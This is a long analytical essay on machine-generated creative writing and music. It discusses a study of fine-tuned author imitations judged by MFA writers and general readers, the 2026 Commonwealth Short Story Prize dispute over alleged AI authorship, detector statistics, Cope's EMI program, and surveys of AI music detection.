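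The study's first version, which had only 131 general readers, found no significant difference between the two groups in their preference for fine-tuned passages. Chakrabarty and Dhillon still report that earlier result. With 516 general readers, the study now shows a clear difference, 70% against 58%, which the first sample was too small to detect.

### Different tastes or random answers

The trained readers agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. On the quality of prompted passages, kappa was 0.41 for trained readers and 0.08 for general readers. Two trained readers judging the same pair made the same choice about 77% of the time, and two general readers did so about 55% of the time. Given how often each group chose the human passage, chance alone would have produced agreement of 60% and 51%.

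A figure of 55% could come from a crowd that mostly clicked at random. If about a third of the general readers had applied one shared standard and the rest had chosen at random, kappa would be about 0.08. Careful readers with different tastes could produce the same figure. Asking people to judge the same pairs again a few weeks later would help to distinguish the two cases, because people with lasting tastes would tend to repeat their choices more often than people clicking at random. The paper reports no such test.

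Other results do rule out pure guessing. If all the general readers had guessed, the prompted models would have won 50% of the 2,850 quality choices, within about two points, but they won 57%. Guessing would also have given the three models similar scores, yet GPT-4o won 62% and Gemini 50%. General readers' kappa for style was also higher with fine-tuned passages (0.26) than with prompted ones (0.10), so they agreed somewhat more when the difference was plain to them.

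To guard against careless answers, Chakrabarty and colleagues required written reasons and excluded people who had a chatbot write them. They also excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, a lenient limit because a pair of passages could run to 900 words and take three or four minutes to read.

The general readers probably had varied tastes, and some probably weren't trying very hard. One reader's choice is a poor guide to another's, but the average of hundreds is a reasonable measure of what the group likes. Careless answers pull that average towards 50%, so the general readers who paid attention may well have favoured the machine by more than 57%.

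Their written reasons also suggest a real difference in taste. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers mostly praised passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "unbearably long", although Wallace is known for long sentences. Trained readers wrote longer explanations, quoted more often and paid more attention to the narrator's point of view. The question favoured smooth prose, because it asked readers to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness but not originality. But trained readers answered the same question and still mostly chose the human passages.

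### Whether agreement makes the trained readers right

In one pair, both passages described Kant, a character from a book by Tony Tulathimutte. Kant comes out as gay in an email to everyone he knows and gets a disappointingly mild response. The prompted GPT-4o compared his draft subject lines to tarot cards and the weeks that followed to an overcooked spaghetti noodle. Its passage ended by explaining that this was a hero's journey without a villain. All three trained readers chose the human passage. Two objected to the noodle, two objected to the tarot cards, and one complained that the ending spelled out what the reader already knew.

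These objections are specific enough for anyone to judge against the passage, which makes the agreement more convincing than a shared dislike without reasons. But the writers may agree because they learned the same rules. Nearly all of the 28 were MFA students, aged 25 to 35, at American universities. "Show, don't tell" is an old slogan of such programmes, and a passage that explains its own meaning breaks that rule. Readers from another literary tradition might agree just as strongly and choose differently.

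The trained readers had also just written for the same contest. The researchers kept them from judging their own passages, but a reader might still recognise a scene from a brief and favour the version that handled it as their own had. Training also did not always stop them from choosing the passage that was easier to read. In an interview after the experiment, one writer who had preferred machine passages admitted to "looking primarily for just readability", perhaps passing over something newer.

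### How much clichés explain

Chakrabarty and colleagues tried to measure what trained readers disliked in the prompted passages by running the detector Pangram on every passage. It flagged 97% of the prompted passages, one of the 30 fine-tuned passages and none of the human ones. Among prompted and human passages, those with high Pangram scores did much worse with trained readers. The readers never saw the scores, so the researchers treated the scores as a measure of how machine-like each passage was.

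They then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. They first looked for features of the text that predicted the Pangram score. The strongest was cliché density, the percentage of a passage's words that belong to clichés. (A Claude model listed possible clichés, and two of the researchers kept only those they both accepted.) Next, they predicted readers' choices from the Pangram score and these features together. If the score predicts choices less strongly once clichés are included, clichés may explain part of its effect.

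Clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between the Pangram score and trained readers' choices. Clichés and two other features together accounted for 25.4%. For fine-tuned passages, the figures were 1.3% and −3.2%, both close to zero.

The paper's abstract concludes that readers' preferences reversed because fine-tuning removed stylistic quirks such as clichés. That conclusion is too strong, because these quirks leave about three-quarters of the link between Pangram scores and readers' preferences unexplained. The figures for fine-tuned passages add little support, because only one of those passages had a high Pangram score and there was hardly any link left to explain.

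The Pangram score also adds less to the analysis than it seems to, because it was nearly always close to 0 for human passages and close to 1 for prompted ones. In practice, it was a label for who wrote the passage. Its estimated effect on trained readers' quality choices, on the logarithmic scale the researchers used, is −2.01, almost the same as the plain difference between prompted and human passages, which is −2.02. The analysis therefore shows only that clichés account for about a sixth of the trained readers' preference for human passages over prompted ones. This is a correlation, since nobody removed the clichés from a passage and asked readers to judge it again.

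Some of the rest may come from habits that are harder to count. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon says that trained readers were especially sensitive to over-explained emotions and to a smoothness that did not feel earned. Gemini's imitation of Junot Díaz has both. In the original, a man who has cheated on his fiancée takes her to a beach, where she stares at the rocks and tells him not to touch her. Gemini's version includes the line "some things, once broken, can never be truly fixed". A count of clichés can detect the stock phrase but not the decision to explain the scene. One trained reader objected that the line tells readers exactly what to conclude, whereas Díaz lets them work it out from what the fiancée does.

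### Fine-tuning as a remedy for generic prose

Post-training tends to push a chatbot towards a generic default style, while fine-tuning on one author gives it a much more specific style to imitate. Dhillon's explanation is that the fine-tuned model has learned the author's recurring rhythms and word choices, so it no longer has to infer a voice from a short brief. GPT-4o's win rate for style among trained readers rose from 32% with prompting to 74% with fine-tuning.

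The model trained on Tulathimutte also wrote about Kant's email. It called the replies "a turbocharged Like button" and gave the narrator a rude, self-mocking voice full of internet slang. All three trained readers preferred its passage to the human one that had beaten the prompted GPT-4o, and found its narrator more distinctive. A general reader preferred the human passage because the machine's was hard to grasp and had to be reread.

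That reader was not typical. General readers chose the fine-tuned passages for quality 70% of the time, and passages from prompted GPT-4o 62% of the time. If they had wanted only the smoothest and most predictable prose, they should have chosen the model's passages less often once it sounded more like Díaz or Tulathimutte. The eight-point rise is approximate because the two sets of passages covered different numbers of authors, but there is no sign that general readers preferred the generic style.

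Fine-tuning also let nearly all the passages evade Pangram and all of them evade GPTZero, which had flagged 91% of the prompted passages. This fits the mathematical limit on detection, which tightens as a model's text becomes more like human writing. Detectors that work well on ordinary chatbot prose may therefore fail on a model trained to sound like one novelist.

When a fine-tuned model left out part of the summary or copied the original, the researchers generated a new passage. They then had GPT-4o correct errors and awkward constructions in the fine-tuned passages. The human passages kept their errors, including the misspelling "fanatasizing" in the one about Kant. Some of the fine-tuned models' advantage may come from this editing.

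It is also unclear how much of an author's work the method needs. The Decoder's title *AI models can mimic famous authors' writing styles using just two books* is optimistic. Tulathimutte had written only two books, and the passage from the model trained on them did well with trained readers on quality but worst of all 30 on style, winning 18% of the time. Dhillon suggests that two books may not have been enough, and that humour with such sharp changes of tone is hard to copy. Across all 30 authors, the researchers found no relationship between the amount of training text and the results, but with one passage per author, their estimate is very imprecise. For an extra ten million tokens, about the difference between the smallest and largest collections, it is consistent with anything from a loss of 19 percentage points in style to a gain of 37.

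The median cost of fine-tuning a model on an author and generating 100,000 words was $81, while the MFA writers would have earned $25,000 for that much text at the study's rate. The $81 covers only raw passages, which somebody would still have to turn into a book. Fine-tuning also carries a legal risk. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that models fine-tuned on authors' books can reproduce long stretches of copyrighted books word for word.

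### The human side of the contest

Literary Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us* says that creative writing students preferred machine imitations of Díaz, Tulathimutte and others to the writers' own work, or could not tell the difference. The fifty-author study did not test this. It compared machine imitations only with imitations by other people. The researchers left out the original passages because readers might have recognised them or found them online. In the style task, readers saw the original only as a reference for judging the imitations.

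Imitation suited the fine-tuned model better than it suited the writers. The model was fine-tuned only to imitate the author in question, and on average it had 583 times as much text to learn from as the brief contained. The writers had 20 excerpts, plus whatever they remembered of an author they had chosen, and writing programmes mostly encourage students to develop their own voice. Chakrabarty and Dhillon reply that writers have always learned by imitation, and that choosing words for a given scene still takes judgement. This is a fair defence of the task, but it doesn't show that the model would beat the same writers at stories they wanted to tell.

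Mauk's objection to short extracts applies to this study too. The researchers answer that a few hundred words are enough to show a writer's voice, and that models at the time could not keep a long narrative coherent. Dhillon expects models to imitate voice in longer work before they can imitate plot and character, and says the team is now studying long-form prose. The 2026 revision added readers but no new passages, so the results still concern models from 2024. Trained readers chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prompted passages 43% of the time, so a newer model might match the MFA writers in a similar test without fine-tuning.

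Readers also saw only one passage from each fine-tuned model, so the results don't show how soon the model trained on Haruki Murakami's books, for example, would start repeating itself.

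## The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize

Literary prizes rely on the kind of trained readers who, in the fifty-author study, usually preferred people's writing to a prompted chatbot's. In May 2026, readers online began to suspect that the judges of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, a large international award, had chosen a machine-written story. The author denied it, and the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, reviewed the winning entries and cleared them all. Unlike researchers in an experiment, who know who wrote each text and can count the judges' mistakes, outsiders here have to weigh indirect evidence.

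The prize is free to enter and accepts unpublished stories of 2,000 to 5,000 words. Writers submitted 7,806 stories in 2026, according to the Commonwealth Foundation's *Revisit the 2026 prize*. Readers who do not know the authors' names choose a longlist of 200, and a chair and five judges then pick about 25 finalists, five regional winners and an overall winner. On 13 May the Foundation announced that Jamir Nazir of Trinidad and Tobago had won the Caribbean prize with "The Serpent in the Grove". In the story, a poor farmer becomes obsessed with a woman who works in the village rum shack and plans to kill his wife by tricking her into falling down a well. *Granta*, a British literary magazine that had published the regional winners since 2012, put the story on its website.

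On 18 May Nabeel Qureshi, an entrepreneur and writer, posted on X that a ChatGPT story had won the prize. In his New Statesman account of the affair, *Art against the machine* (2026), he says he was certain within a few sentences. Another user ran the story through the detector Pangram, which labelled it 100% AI-generated. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who writes about AI, called the win "a Turing Test of sorts".

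The Foundation responded the next day in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, a statement by its director-general. Farook (2026) said that all the shortlisted writers had declared that they used no AI. Farook added that the prize did not use detectors because uploading unpublished fiction to one raised problems of consent and ownership, and that the prize had to operate "on the principle of trust" until a reliable method existed.

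*Granta* had no part in the judging, but it asked the chatbot Claude about the story. Its publisher, Rausing (2026), reported Claude's conclusion that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". This means that a person probably had a machine's help, though it is easy to misread as the opposite. Claude also judged two passages, a morning greeting and a paragraph about an acre of land, most likely to be human. The statement doesn't name the version of Claude, which matters because chatbots became much better at recognising machine prose between 2024 and late 2026.

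Nazir maintained that the story was his own work. According to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026), he argued on LinkedIn that detectors wrongly flag highly polished human prose. He also told *The Observer* that chronic health conditions prevent him from typing at a desk for long, so he dictates to speech-to-text software and edits very little at the keyboard.

The Foundation announced the result of its review on 22 June. It said in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026) that it had interviewed all the regional winners, examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and consulted the judges. It said it was satisfied that "AI was not used to write the winning stories". By then *Granta* had changed its editorial policy. Scroll.in reported that the magazine would stop publishing the winners, and cited the controversy over the 2026 selection. Nazir won the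 overall prize on 30 June, according to Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026).

### The praise and the sentences

Sharma Taylor, the Jamaican novelist who judged the Caribbean region, called Nazir's language "sublime—precise yet richly evocative" and admired its economy, restraint and "quiet authority". She didn't quote any sentences, but the critics did, and some of the phrases they chose are easier to defend than others.

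Marlon James, the Jamaican winner of the Booker Prize, told people to forget about AI for a moment and consider that an international competition had rewarded the line "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink". The line doesn't specify which quality of a sink is relevant. A sympathetic reader may picture early light coming through a kitchen window and brightening a place of dull work, but a reader could as easily picture a plughole. Some readers may therefore find the simile economical, while others see only two nouns that happen to begin with the same letter.

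Qureshi also objected to the description of a woman as having "the kind of walking that made benches become men", which he thought seemed odder the more one thought about it. This phrase does have a fairly clear meaning. The men on the benches sit so still that they seem part of the furniture, and they come to life when she passes. A reader can dislike the joke, but it is compressed in the way Taylor described.

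The sentence "The grove isn't a ledger; it's a mouth" has the "It's not X, it's Y" pattern that many people associate with chatbots. Critics of the pattern object that writers use it to deny something nobody has suggested, so that the second half sounds like a discovery. Here the denial has some purpose, because the villagers say that the grove doesn't forget, and a ledger is a record. A mouth also suits a story about a well that is meant to swallow someone. Critics could still object that the sentence draws attention to its own significance.

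New Statesman's *Don't blame AI for bad writing* (2026) says that something is humming, hushed or silent in nearly every sentence, and that models asked for subtle prose tend to write about quietness instead of writing quietly. This is a good objection to the word "restraint", whoever wrote the story, because repeatedly mentioning silence doesn't make prose restrained.

The same article suggests that some lines, such as "Sun on galvanise is a cruel instrument", are too opaque for a machine to have written. But "galvanise" is an ordinary Caribbean word for corrugated metal roofing, and a Trinidadian reader would probably picture a hot, glaring roof. The critic's mistake happens to favour Nazir, but it shows how easily a reader from elsewhere can take regional vocabulary for strangeness.

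### What nobody asked the judges

The judges chose the stories they thought best, and nobody had asked them to detect machine writing. Their decision was therefore closer to a blind preference than to the failed attempt at detection that Mollick's comparison with the Turing test implies. They were wrong about the author only if a machine, rather than Nazir, wrote the story. Even then, they had no particular reason to look for machine writing, and their admiration could still have been sincere.

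At least seven people read each winning story, but extra readers do little to catch machine-written prose if none of them is looking for it. Literary training may not help them notice it either. The freelancers who recognised machine-written articles so well had spent a lot of time editing chatbot prose, and Qureshi, too, says he recognised the rhythms from heavy use of AI. His certainty is weaker evidence than it seems, because readers who suspected nothing had no reason to post about it. Even the freelancers sometimes mistook human articles for machine-written ones when judging alone.

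Most of the later critics read the story after hearing that a machine might have written it, and in experiments an AI label alone lowers readers' opinion of a text. The judges read it without that suspicion, so the accusation affected their verdict on the prose less than it affected most of what people wrote after 18 May. Readers can still check specific objections, such as James's, against the sentence.

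Warning the judges to look out for AI would have changed their task and risked making them overconfident. Brief training raised crowd workers' confidence much faster than their accuracy, and judges watching for chatbot habits might have rejected a human story full of odd similes.

Lina Abushouk, whose essay Global Voices quotes, is more critical of the panel. She argues that phrases such as "richly evocative" are now used without any attention to the sentences, and that expectations of "authentic" postcolonial fiction (dense atmosphere, hard labour, poverty, endurance) are so fixed that a language model can reproduce them. If she is right, the story's generic qualities would explain why it won but not reveal who wrote it, since a person can learn the same formula from the same books. The Spectator's *AI paranoia has come for fiction* (2026) makes a similar charge without the postcolonial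 argument, describing AI as very good at the solemn similes people produce when trying to write finely.

### Style, regional English and the detector

The case against Nazir's authorship began with the story's style. Besides the humming and the denials, critics pointed to aphorisms that sound profound but mean little. The literary scholar James O'Sullivan, also quoted by Global Voices, considers staged negation one of the most reliable features of literary writing by current models. He also thinks it possible that Nazir wrote the story and that it simply follows a formula.

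Somebody would have to show that such habits are rarer in comparable human fiction before they could count as evidence. Global Voices counted about 28 dashes in the story's 3,385 words, or one every 121 words, but that figure is uninformative without the rate in other entries. People may also be picking up the habits from chatbots. The *New Statesman* article cites Max Planck Institute research that found words such as "delve" and "meticulous" became more common in spoken conversation after ChatGPT appeared. O'Sullivan suggests stylometry, which compares how often writers use very common words such as "the" and "of". Nazir has published books, so a researcher could compare the story with his earlier work, though much of that is poetry.

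Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, calls detectors unreliable and biased against "non-standard" English, citing research from Stanford. According to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), that research dates from 2023, before Pangram was available, and most studies of Pangram have found no false positives on non-native English. But tests on people who learned English as a foreign language are weak evidence about Caribbean literary prose, since many Trinidadians have spoken English or an English-based Creole all their lives. NPR also notes that all the authors accused in that year's prize scandals were nonwhite. Even an unbiased detector produces a biased set of accusations if people run it mainly on some writers' work.

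Pangram's 100% score means that the program classified every segment of the story as AI. The score is the fraction of segments classified this way, not a probability, and the company does not present 100% as certainty that a machine wrote the story (Pangram, 2026).

The company then ran every regional winner since 2012 through the program and reported signs of AI in one winner from 2025, three from 2026 and none from earlier years. The stories from 2012 to 2024, about 65 at five a year, are a useful comparison group because they came from the same regions and were chosen by similar panels. *The Atlantic* later reported that Pangram had also labelled all 25 previous winners of the Caine Prize for African Writing as human. The absence of flags across these roughly 90 prize-winning stories is reassuring, but a detector that wrongly flagged 3% of such stories would still have about a 6% chance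 of flagging none of the 90. Older stories that had been online for years could also have been in Pangram's training data.

If the false positive rate were 3% and errors were independent, the program would flag at least three of five human-written winners about once in 4,000 years of the prize. Luck alone is therefore a poor explanation for the 2026 results. But the errors might not be independent, because one panel chose all five stories and may have liked a style that the program wrongly flags. Recent human writing may also resemble chatbot prose more than older writing did.

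### What a positive result means

Suppose that machines wrote 1% of a prize's 7,800 entries, and that a detector catches 97% of machine-written stories and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. These rates are assumptions, and nobody knows the true share for the Commonwealth prize. The detector would flag about 76 machine-written stories and 77 human ones, so just under half of its flags would be right.

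The same calculation can be written in terms of odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate)

Before the test, the odds that a story is machine-written are 1 to 99. A positive result multiplies these odds by 97 ÷ 1, giving 97 to 99, or a probability of 49%. That probability depends heavily on how many entries are machine-written and how often the detector flags a human story, and people in this dispute disagree about both.

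| Share of entries written by machine | False positive rate 3% | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 49% | 99% |
| 23% | 91% | 97% | over 99.9% |

(Each figure is the probability that a flagged story is machine-written, if the detector catches 97% of such stories.)

The 23% comes from Japan's Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award, which allows AI. Yu reports in *Award-Winning AI Literature* that the organisers counted 491 of its 2,107 entries in 2026 as partly AI-created. That figure is high for this purpose because it includes even a winning story whose author had apparently used AI only to name a fictional disease, which no detector would pick up. A prize that asks writers to declare their work original should receive fewer machine-written entries, but some entrants will ignore the rule.

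The false positive rate in the right-hand column is close to what Pangram has achieved on large collections of ordinary text. If Pangram does as well on Caribbean literary fiction, a flag is strong evidence even when cheating is rare. The 90 unflagged prizewinners can't confirm a rate that low or rule out the rate in the left-hand column.

Readers already suspected Nazir's story when somebody ran the test, and they and the detector were probably responding to some of the same features of the prose. Starting from higher odds of machine authorship than for a random entry because the story sounds like a chatbot, and then raising them again because the detector flagged it, partly counts the same evidence twice.

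Qureshi proposes that prizes screen their candidates with such software and have human experts investigate the stories it flags. In a shortlist of 25, even software with a 3% false positive rate would wrongly flag fewer than one human story a year on average. The Foundation's objection about unpublished work applies to entrants who have not agreed to the check, but a prize could ask for permission in its rules. The objection is weaker for the five winning stories, which anyone could read on *Granta*'s website by the time of the review.

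### Drafts as evidence of authorship

Drafts can provide evidence of authorship that the finished story doesn't. If a writer worked on a story for weeks, the drafts may include discarded openings, earlier character names and notes for scenes that never appeared. Files saved before any accusation are especially useful because the author had less reason to fake them.

The Caine Prize gave a fuller account of such a review than the Commonwealth Foundation did. In October 2026 *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had flagged almost all of "The Blue Fighter", the winning story by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza. Kundizeza denied using AI. The Caine Prize's *Press* page describes a month-long investigation that included interviews with the author, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. An independent digital forensics investigator examined the metadata of four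 Word drafts, which represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The author and the magazine also documented how the story had developed between April and June 2025. The review found no evidence of generative AI, and the Caine Prize upheld the award.

Editing time shows that someone worked on a document, but not where the words came from. A person can retype a chatbot's sentences or ask it for a rough draft. Correspondence with other people is harder to invent afterwards, which is why the magazine's records strengthen the Caine Prize's case. Missing drafts prove little, since some writers overwrite a single file. Nazir says he dictates and barely edits, which might leave few typed revisions. Recordings or dictation logs would be more informative if he had kept them.

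The Commonwealth Foundation published none of the material it examined, so outsiders can't judge how much that material should change their view. The Foundation may have had good reasons, since it says many finalists are new writers to whom it owes a duty of care. Its reviewers still saw evidence about how the stories were written that neither Pangram nor the critics had.

The publisher Hachette responded differently to a similar suspicion about *Shy Girl*, a horror novel that Mia Ballard had first published herself. In March 2026, readers and *The New York Times* raised the possibility that the book contained AI-generated text, and Hachette then cancelled the planned American edition and withdrew the British one. Ballard denied using AI and said that an acquaintance who had edited the self-published version had used it. An author's early drafts can be genuine even if somebody else later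 added machine-written changes, so an investigator would have to compare the drafts with the final version sentence by sentence.

People also disagree about how much AI help writers should be allowed. Jarrel de Matas, a humanities scholar interviewed by Global Voices, would accept AI for spelling, grammar and research if the writer disclosed it, but he thinks asking a model for ideas gives it authority over the creative process. The Brooklyn Caribbean Literary Festival bans language models even for editing. The Commonwealth Foundation has postponed the opening of its 2027 competition until January while it reviews its rules, according to its *Commonwealth Short Story Prize* page.

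## Listeners judging machine-made music

In October 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard three short keyboard pieces in the style of Johann Sebastian Bach and voted on who had composed each one. One was by Bach, one was by Steve Larson, who taught music theory at the university, and one was by a computer program called Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI). Johnson (1997) reported in *Music by the numbers* that the audience took EMI's piece for Bach's and Larson's for the computer's. Unlike the Commonwealth judges, these listeners had been asked to look for a machine's work.

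### How EMI recombined Bach

In 1981, David Cope, a composer at the University of California at Santa Cruz, began writing EMI, a program that cuts up existing pieces and joins the fragments in a new order. In his 1991 article *Recombinant Music*, Cope compares it to the musical dice games of the 18th century, in which players threw dice to choose each bar from a table. Mozart's game has 16 bars with 11 choices for each, allowing 11¹⁶ (about 46 million billion) versions. The versions work because Mozart wrote the bars to fit together. When Cope shuffled single beats from two Mozart sonatas at random, the result was gibberish.

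EMI therefore begins by looking for what Cope calls signatures, short patterns that recur in a composer's works and help listeners recognise the style. It compares melodies by the distance in half steps (the distance between neighbouring piano keys) from each note to the next. Two bars of one Mozart sonata share few notes, but their distances are similar: 0, −1, 1, 4, −3, 1 and 0, −1, 1, 3, −2, 1. If EMI allows distances to differ by one half step, it treats the two bars as the same pattern. It keeps each signature whole and in its usual place, mostly near the end of a phrase.

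The program then labels every fragment by its harmonic function, such as tonic (the chord that sounds like home) or dominant (the chord that leads back to it). It takes the order of functions from one existing piece, fills each place with a fragment of the same function from another piece, and moves notes up or down to smooth the joins. Cope made some decisions himself, such as where phrases would repeat in one imitation of Mozart.

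### What the Oregon audience got wrong

The vote shows that EMI could produce a short piece that an audience accepted as Bach's. It is weak evidence that people in general couldn't tell EMI's music from Bach's, because it involved only one piece by each composer. An audience that assigned the three names at random would attribute EMI's piece to Bach one time in three. A large audience doesn't strengthen the evidence much, since everyone heard the same three pieces and the same feature could mislead them all. EMI also had an advantage over Larson, because it had built its piece from patterns in Bach's music.

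Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who presided over the contest, says in *Sounds Like Bach* that he nearly always played his lecture audiences a few small two-voice pieces, told them that at least one was by Bach and at least one by EMI, and asked for a vote. Usually about two-thirds picked the real Bach. This proportion is rough, but it suggests that the Oregon result was unusual. Musical training did not reliably prevent mistakes. At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, nearly all the composition and theory teachers took an EMI mazurka for genuine Chopin and the Chopin for EMI's.

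Hofstadter told Johnson that three seconds of EMI sounded like Bach, but that after 20 or 30 seconds it stopped making sense, like random lines from a Keats sonnet. The program copies short patterns intact, so it should do best in short passages.

The performance also affected how listeners judged the music. A mechanical piano played EMI's pieces on Cope's first album, and according to Computer History Museum's *Algorithmic Music*, the first three reviews were negative because the playing sounded stiff. Cope was upset that the critics had reviewed the performance and not the composition. In Oregon, the pianist Winifred Kerner, who was married to Larson, played all three pieces, so the audience couldn't identify the machine's piece by how it was played.

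### The claim that 97% of listeners cannot tell

Systems such as Suno and Udio now turn a written request into a finished recording with singing. In November 2025 the French streaming service Deezer (2025) announced that 97% of people can't tell the difference between fully AI-generated and human-made music. Reuters' *Are you listening to bots?* (2025) repeated that 97% of listeners "cannot distinguish" the two, and the headline of Sayers's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* (2026) said that only 3% of listeners can.

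The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults in eight countries. Each person heard three tracks, two by AI and one by people. O'Brien explains in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that participants had to say which tracks, if any, were completely AI-generated, and that one mistake was enough to fail. The table shows how often different kinds of listener would pass such a test.

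| How the listener answers | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Tosses a coin for each track | 12.5% |
| Knows that exactly two tracks are AI and guesses which | 33% |
| Judges each track correctly 70% of the time | 34% |
| Calls one track in five AI, whatever it sounds like | 3% |
| Calls every track human | 0% |

A skilled listener who is right about 70% of tracks would still fail two times out of three, so the pass mark understates people's ability. But if all 9,000 people had guessed at random, about 1,125 should have passed, and only about 270 (3%) did.

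The participants were not guessing at random. They may have been reluctant to call anything AI. Someone who labels each track AI with probability p, regardless of what they hear, passes with probability p² × (1 − p), which is about 3% when p is 0.19. Alternatively, if everyone heard the same three tracks, one misleading track may have caused nearly all of them to fail. Deezer's announcement doesn't specify whether they did, or include results for each track.

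The headline doesn't follow from the pass rate. Average accuracy could have been anywhere from 3%, if everyone who failed got no tracks right, to 68%, if they all got two right. Sayers's version has a further problem, because some of the people who passed may have been lucky. The survey does support the narrower claim that very few people can sort three unfamiliar tracks without a mistake.

Deezer also has an interest in the result, since it sells software that detects AI music. Eighty per cent of participants agreed that AI music needed labels, but they had taken the listening test first. Its results surprised 71% of them, so when Ipsos asked about labels, many had probably just learned that they had failed the test.

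*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), which covers the second survey, from November 2026, reports that 74% of people who use streaming services don't think they have fully AI-generated music in their playlists, "but 57% of people actually do". The two figures describe different people. The 74% comes from the survey, while the 57% comes from about 53,000 new subscribers who joined Deezer from other services in October. The 57% also counts anyone with at least one such track, which is a low threshold. If each of those subscribers had a library of 500 tracks, AI music would need to make up only about 0.17% of the tracks for 57% of the libraries to contain some.

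### Suno songs against independent artists

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a more informative test. The AI songs were ones that Suno users had shared on Reddit between July 2023 and February 2025. The human songs came from a collection that predates Suno, taken from Jamendo, a site for independent artists. Listeners heard pairs with one song of each kind. Two of the pairs were random, with no song repeated. Two others came from a set of ten similar pairs. To build that set, the researchers used software to find songs of the same genre that sounded alike, then picked the closest pairs by hand.

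The researchers used a fifth pair to check attention: the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and a song that opened with a statement that it was not human. They kept the 308 people who knew the Beethoven, identified it correctly and had not heard any of the other songs before. About half had little or no experience playing an instrument.

When listeners picked one song in a pair as the AI one, they were right 53% of the time for random pairs, 66% for similar pairs, and 75% for similar pairs with lyrics. These figures exclude the 43% of answers that were "both", "neither" or "can't say". The researchers hadn't told people that each pair contained exactly one AI song. If those answers are counted as wrong, people were right about 34% of the time. The 53% is also uncertain by about five points either way, so it doesn't rule out a slight ability to identify the AI song in random pairs.

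Similarity could plausibly make pairs easier to judge. A listener comparing a metal song with a pop song mostly notices the difference in genre. When the songs match in genre and mood, the remaining differences are more likely to come from how they were made. Crowd workers were also better at judging GPT-2's stories when they saw human ones beside them. But all the similar pairs came from a set of ten, some of which may just have been easy. When Figueiredo and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed some pairs to be easier than others, the evidence for the effect of similarity weakened (p = 0.10). Their claim that similarity causes better detection needs a test with more pairs.

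### Voices, microphones and musical training

The participants left 317 comments, most often about vocals and lyrics, and often described songs as artificial, generic or robotic. One listener believed a singer was human because "I could hear the air in the microphone, in the p's and b's". Another thought a track seemed human because it made better use of stereo.

Listeners gave similar kinds of reasons whether they called a song human or AI, but comments about the voice, the sound or technical matters such as audio quality were more common among correct answers. Attention to form had been a poor strategy for crowd workers judging GPT-3's text, because the model's spelling and grammar were fluent, but the recordings of these songs still contained usable clues.

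People who had played an instrument for more than ten years had odds of a right answer 1.7 to 3.5 times as high as those with less than a year's practice, depending on the statistical model. Years of formal musical education did not help, and in one version of the analysis they appeared to hurt. This harmful effect is probably not real, because most people with long formal training have also played for a long time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. It disappeared when the researchers left playing experience out of the analysis.

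Knowing about AI music services had a steadier effect, slightly more than doubling the odds in most versions. This fits the evidence from prose, where frequently editing chatbot text seemed to help more than knowing the subject. Although the Eastman teachers knew Chopin well, probably few of them had heard much of EMI's music.

*Mathematical Foundations of Polyphonic Music Generation via Structural Inductive Bias* (2026) overstates the result of a smaller test of experts. Twenty people with more than ten years of musical education heard one piece by Beethoven and one by a program. Nine correctly identified the Beethoven as human, nine chose the program's piece and two were unsure. The paper concludes that even experts can't distinguish the program's music from Beethoven's. But nine right answers out of 18 are compatible with any underlying success rate from about 26% to 74%, and because the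 test used only one piece of each kind, the result may not apply to the program's other pieces.

Listeners, like readers of prose, have sometimes preferred the machine's work. Grötschla and colleagues generated songs from the descriptive tags of Jamendo recordings, and listeners generally preferred the AI versions, according to Figueiredo and colleagues. The human recordings were by independent artists and were not hits, and the researchers had curated the AI songs by hand. Preferences also depend on the version of the system. *Melody or Machine* (2025) ranks songs by how often listeners chose them in blind pairs. It gives a newly collected set of Udio songs a score of 1,093, compared with 887 for the Udio songs from an earlier benchmark. On the usual Elo scale, the new set should win about 77% of comparisons with the old one.

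### Automatic scores and human ears

Developers can't hire listeners every time they adjust a system, so they also use automatic scores. One of the standard ones is the Fréchet audio distance. A neural network turns each clip into a list of numbers that describe its sound, and the score compares the numbers for a set of generated clips with those for a reference set of real music. If the network produced only one number per clip, the formula would be:

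distance = (difference between the averages)² + (difference between the spreads)²

Suppose human songs have an average of 0 and a spread of 1. A system whose songs have an average of 0 and a spread of 0.2 gets a distance of 0.64 because its songs are too alike. A system with a spread of 1 but an average of 0.8 also gets 0.64. As with prose, a listener who hears only one song from each system would miss the first system's lack of variety.

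A distance of 0 means that the generated songs match the human reference set, so the score also penalizes a system for differing from the human songs when listeners like its songs *better*, as they did in Grötschla's experiment. *The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge* (2026), which describes a competition for programs that rate songs, cites a finding by Tailleur and colleagues that how well the distance matches human perception depends on the choice of network. They studied environmental sounds, so the size of the problem may differ for music.

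Developers therefore still pay people to listen. For *YuE2* (2026), a report on a music generator, 62 trained listeners compared songs without knowing which system had made them. They gave separate verdicts on musicality, audio quality, vocals, accompaniment, how well the song followed the request, and overall quality. They had to listen to at least 30 seconds of each song, which is enough to judge a voice but perhaps not whether the song stays good to the end.

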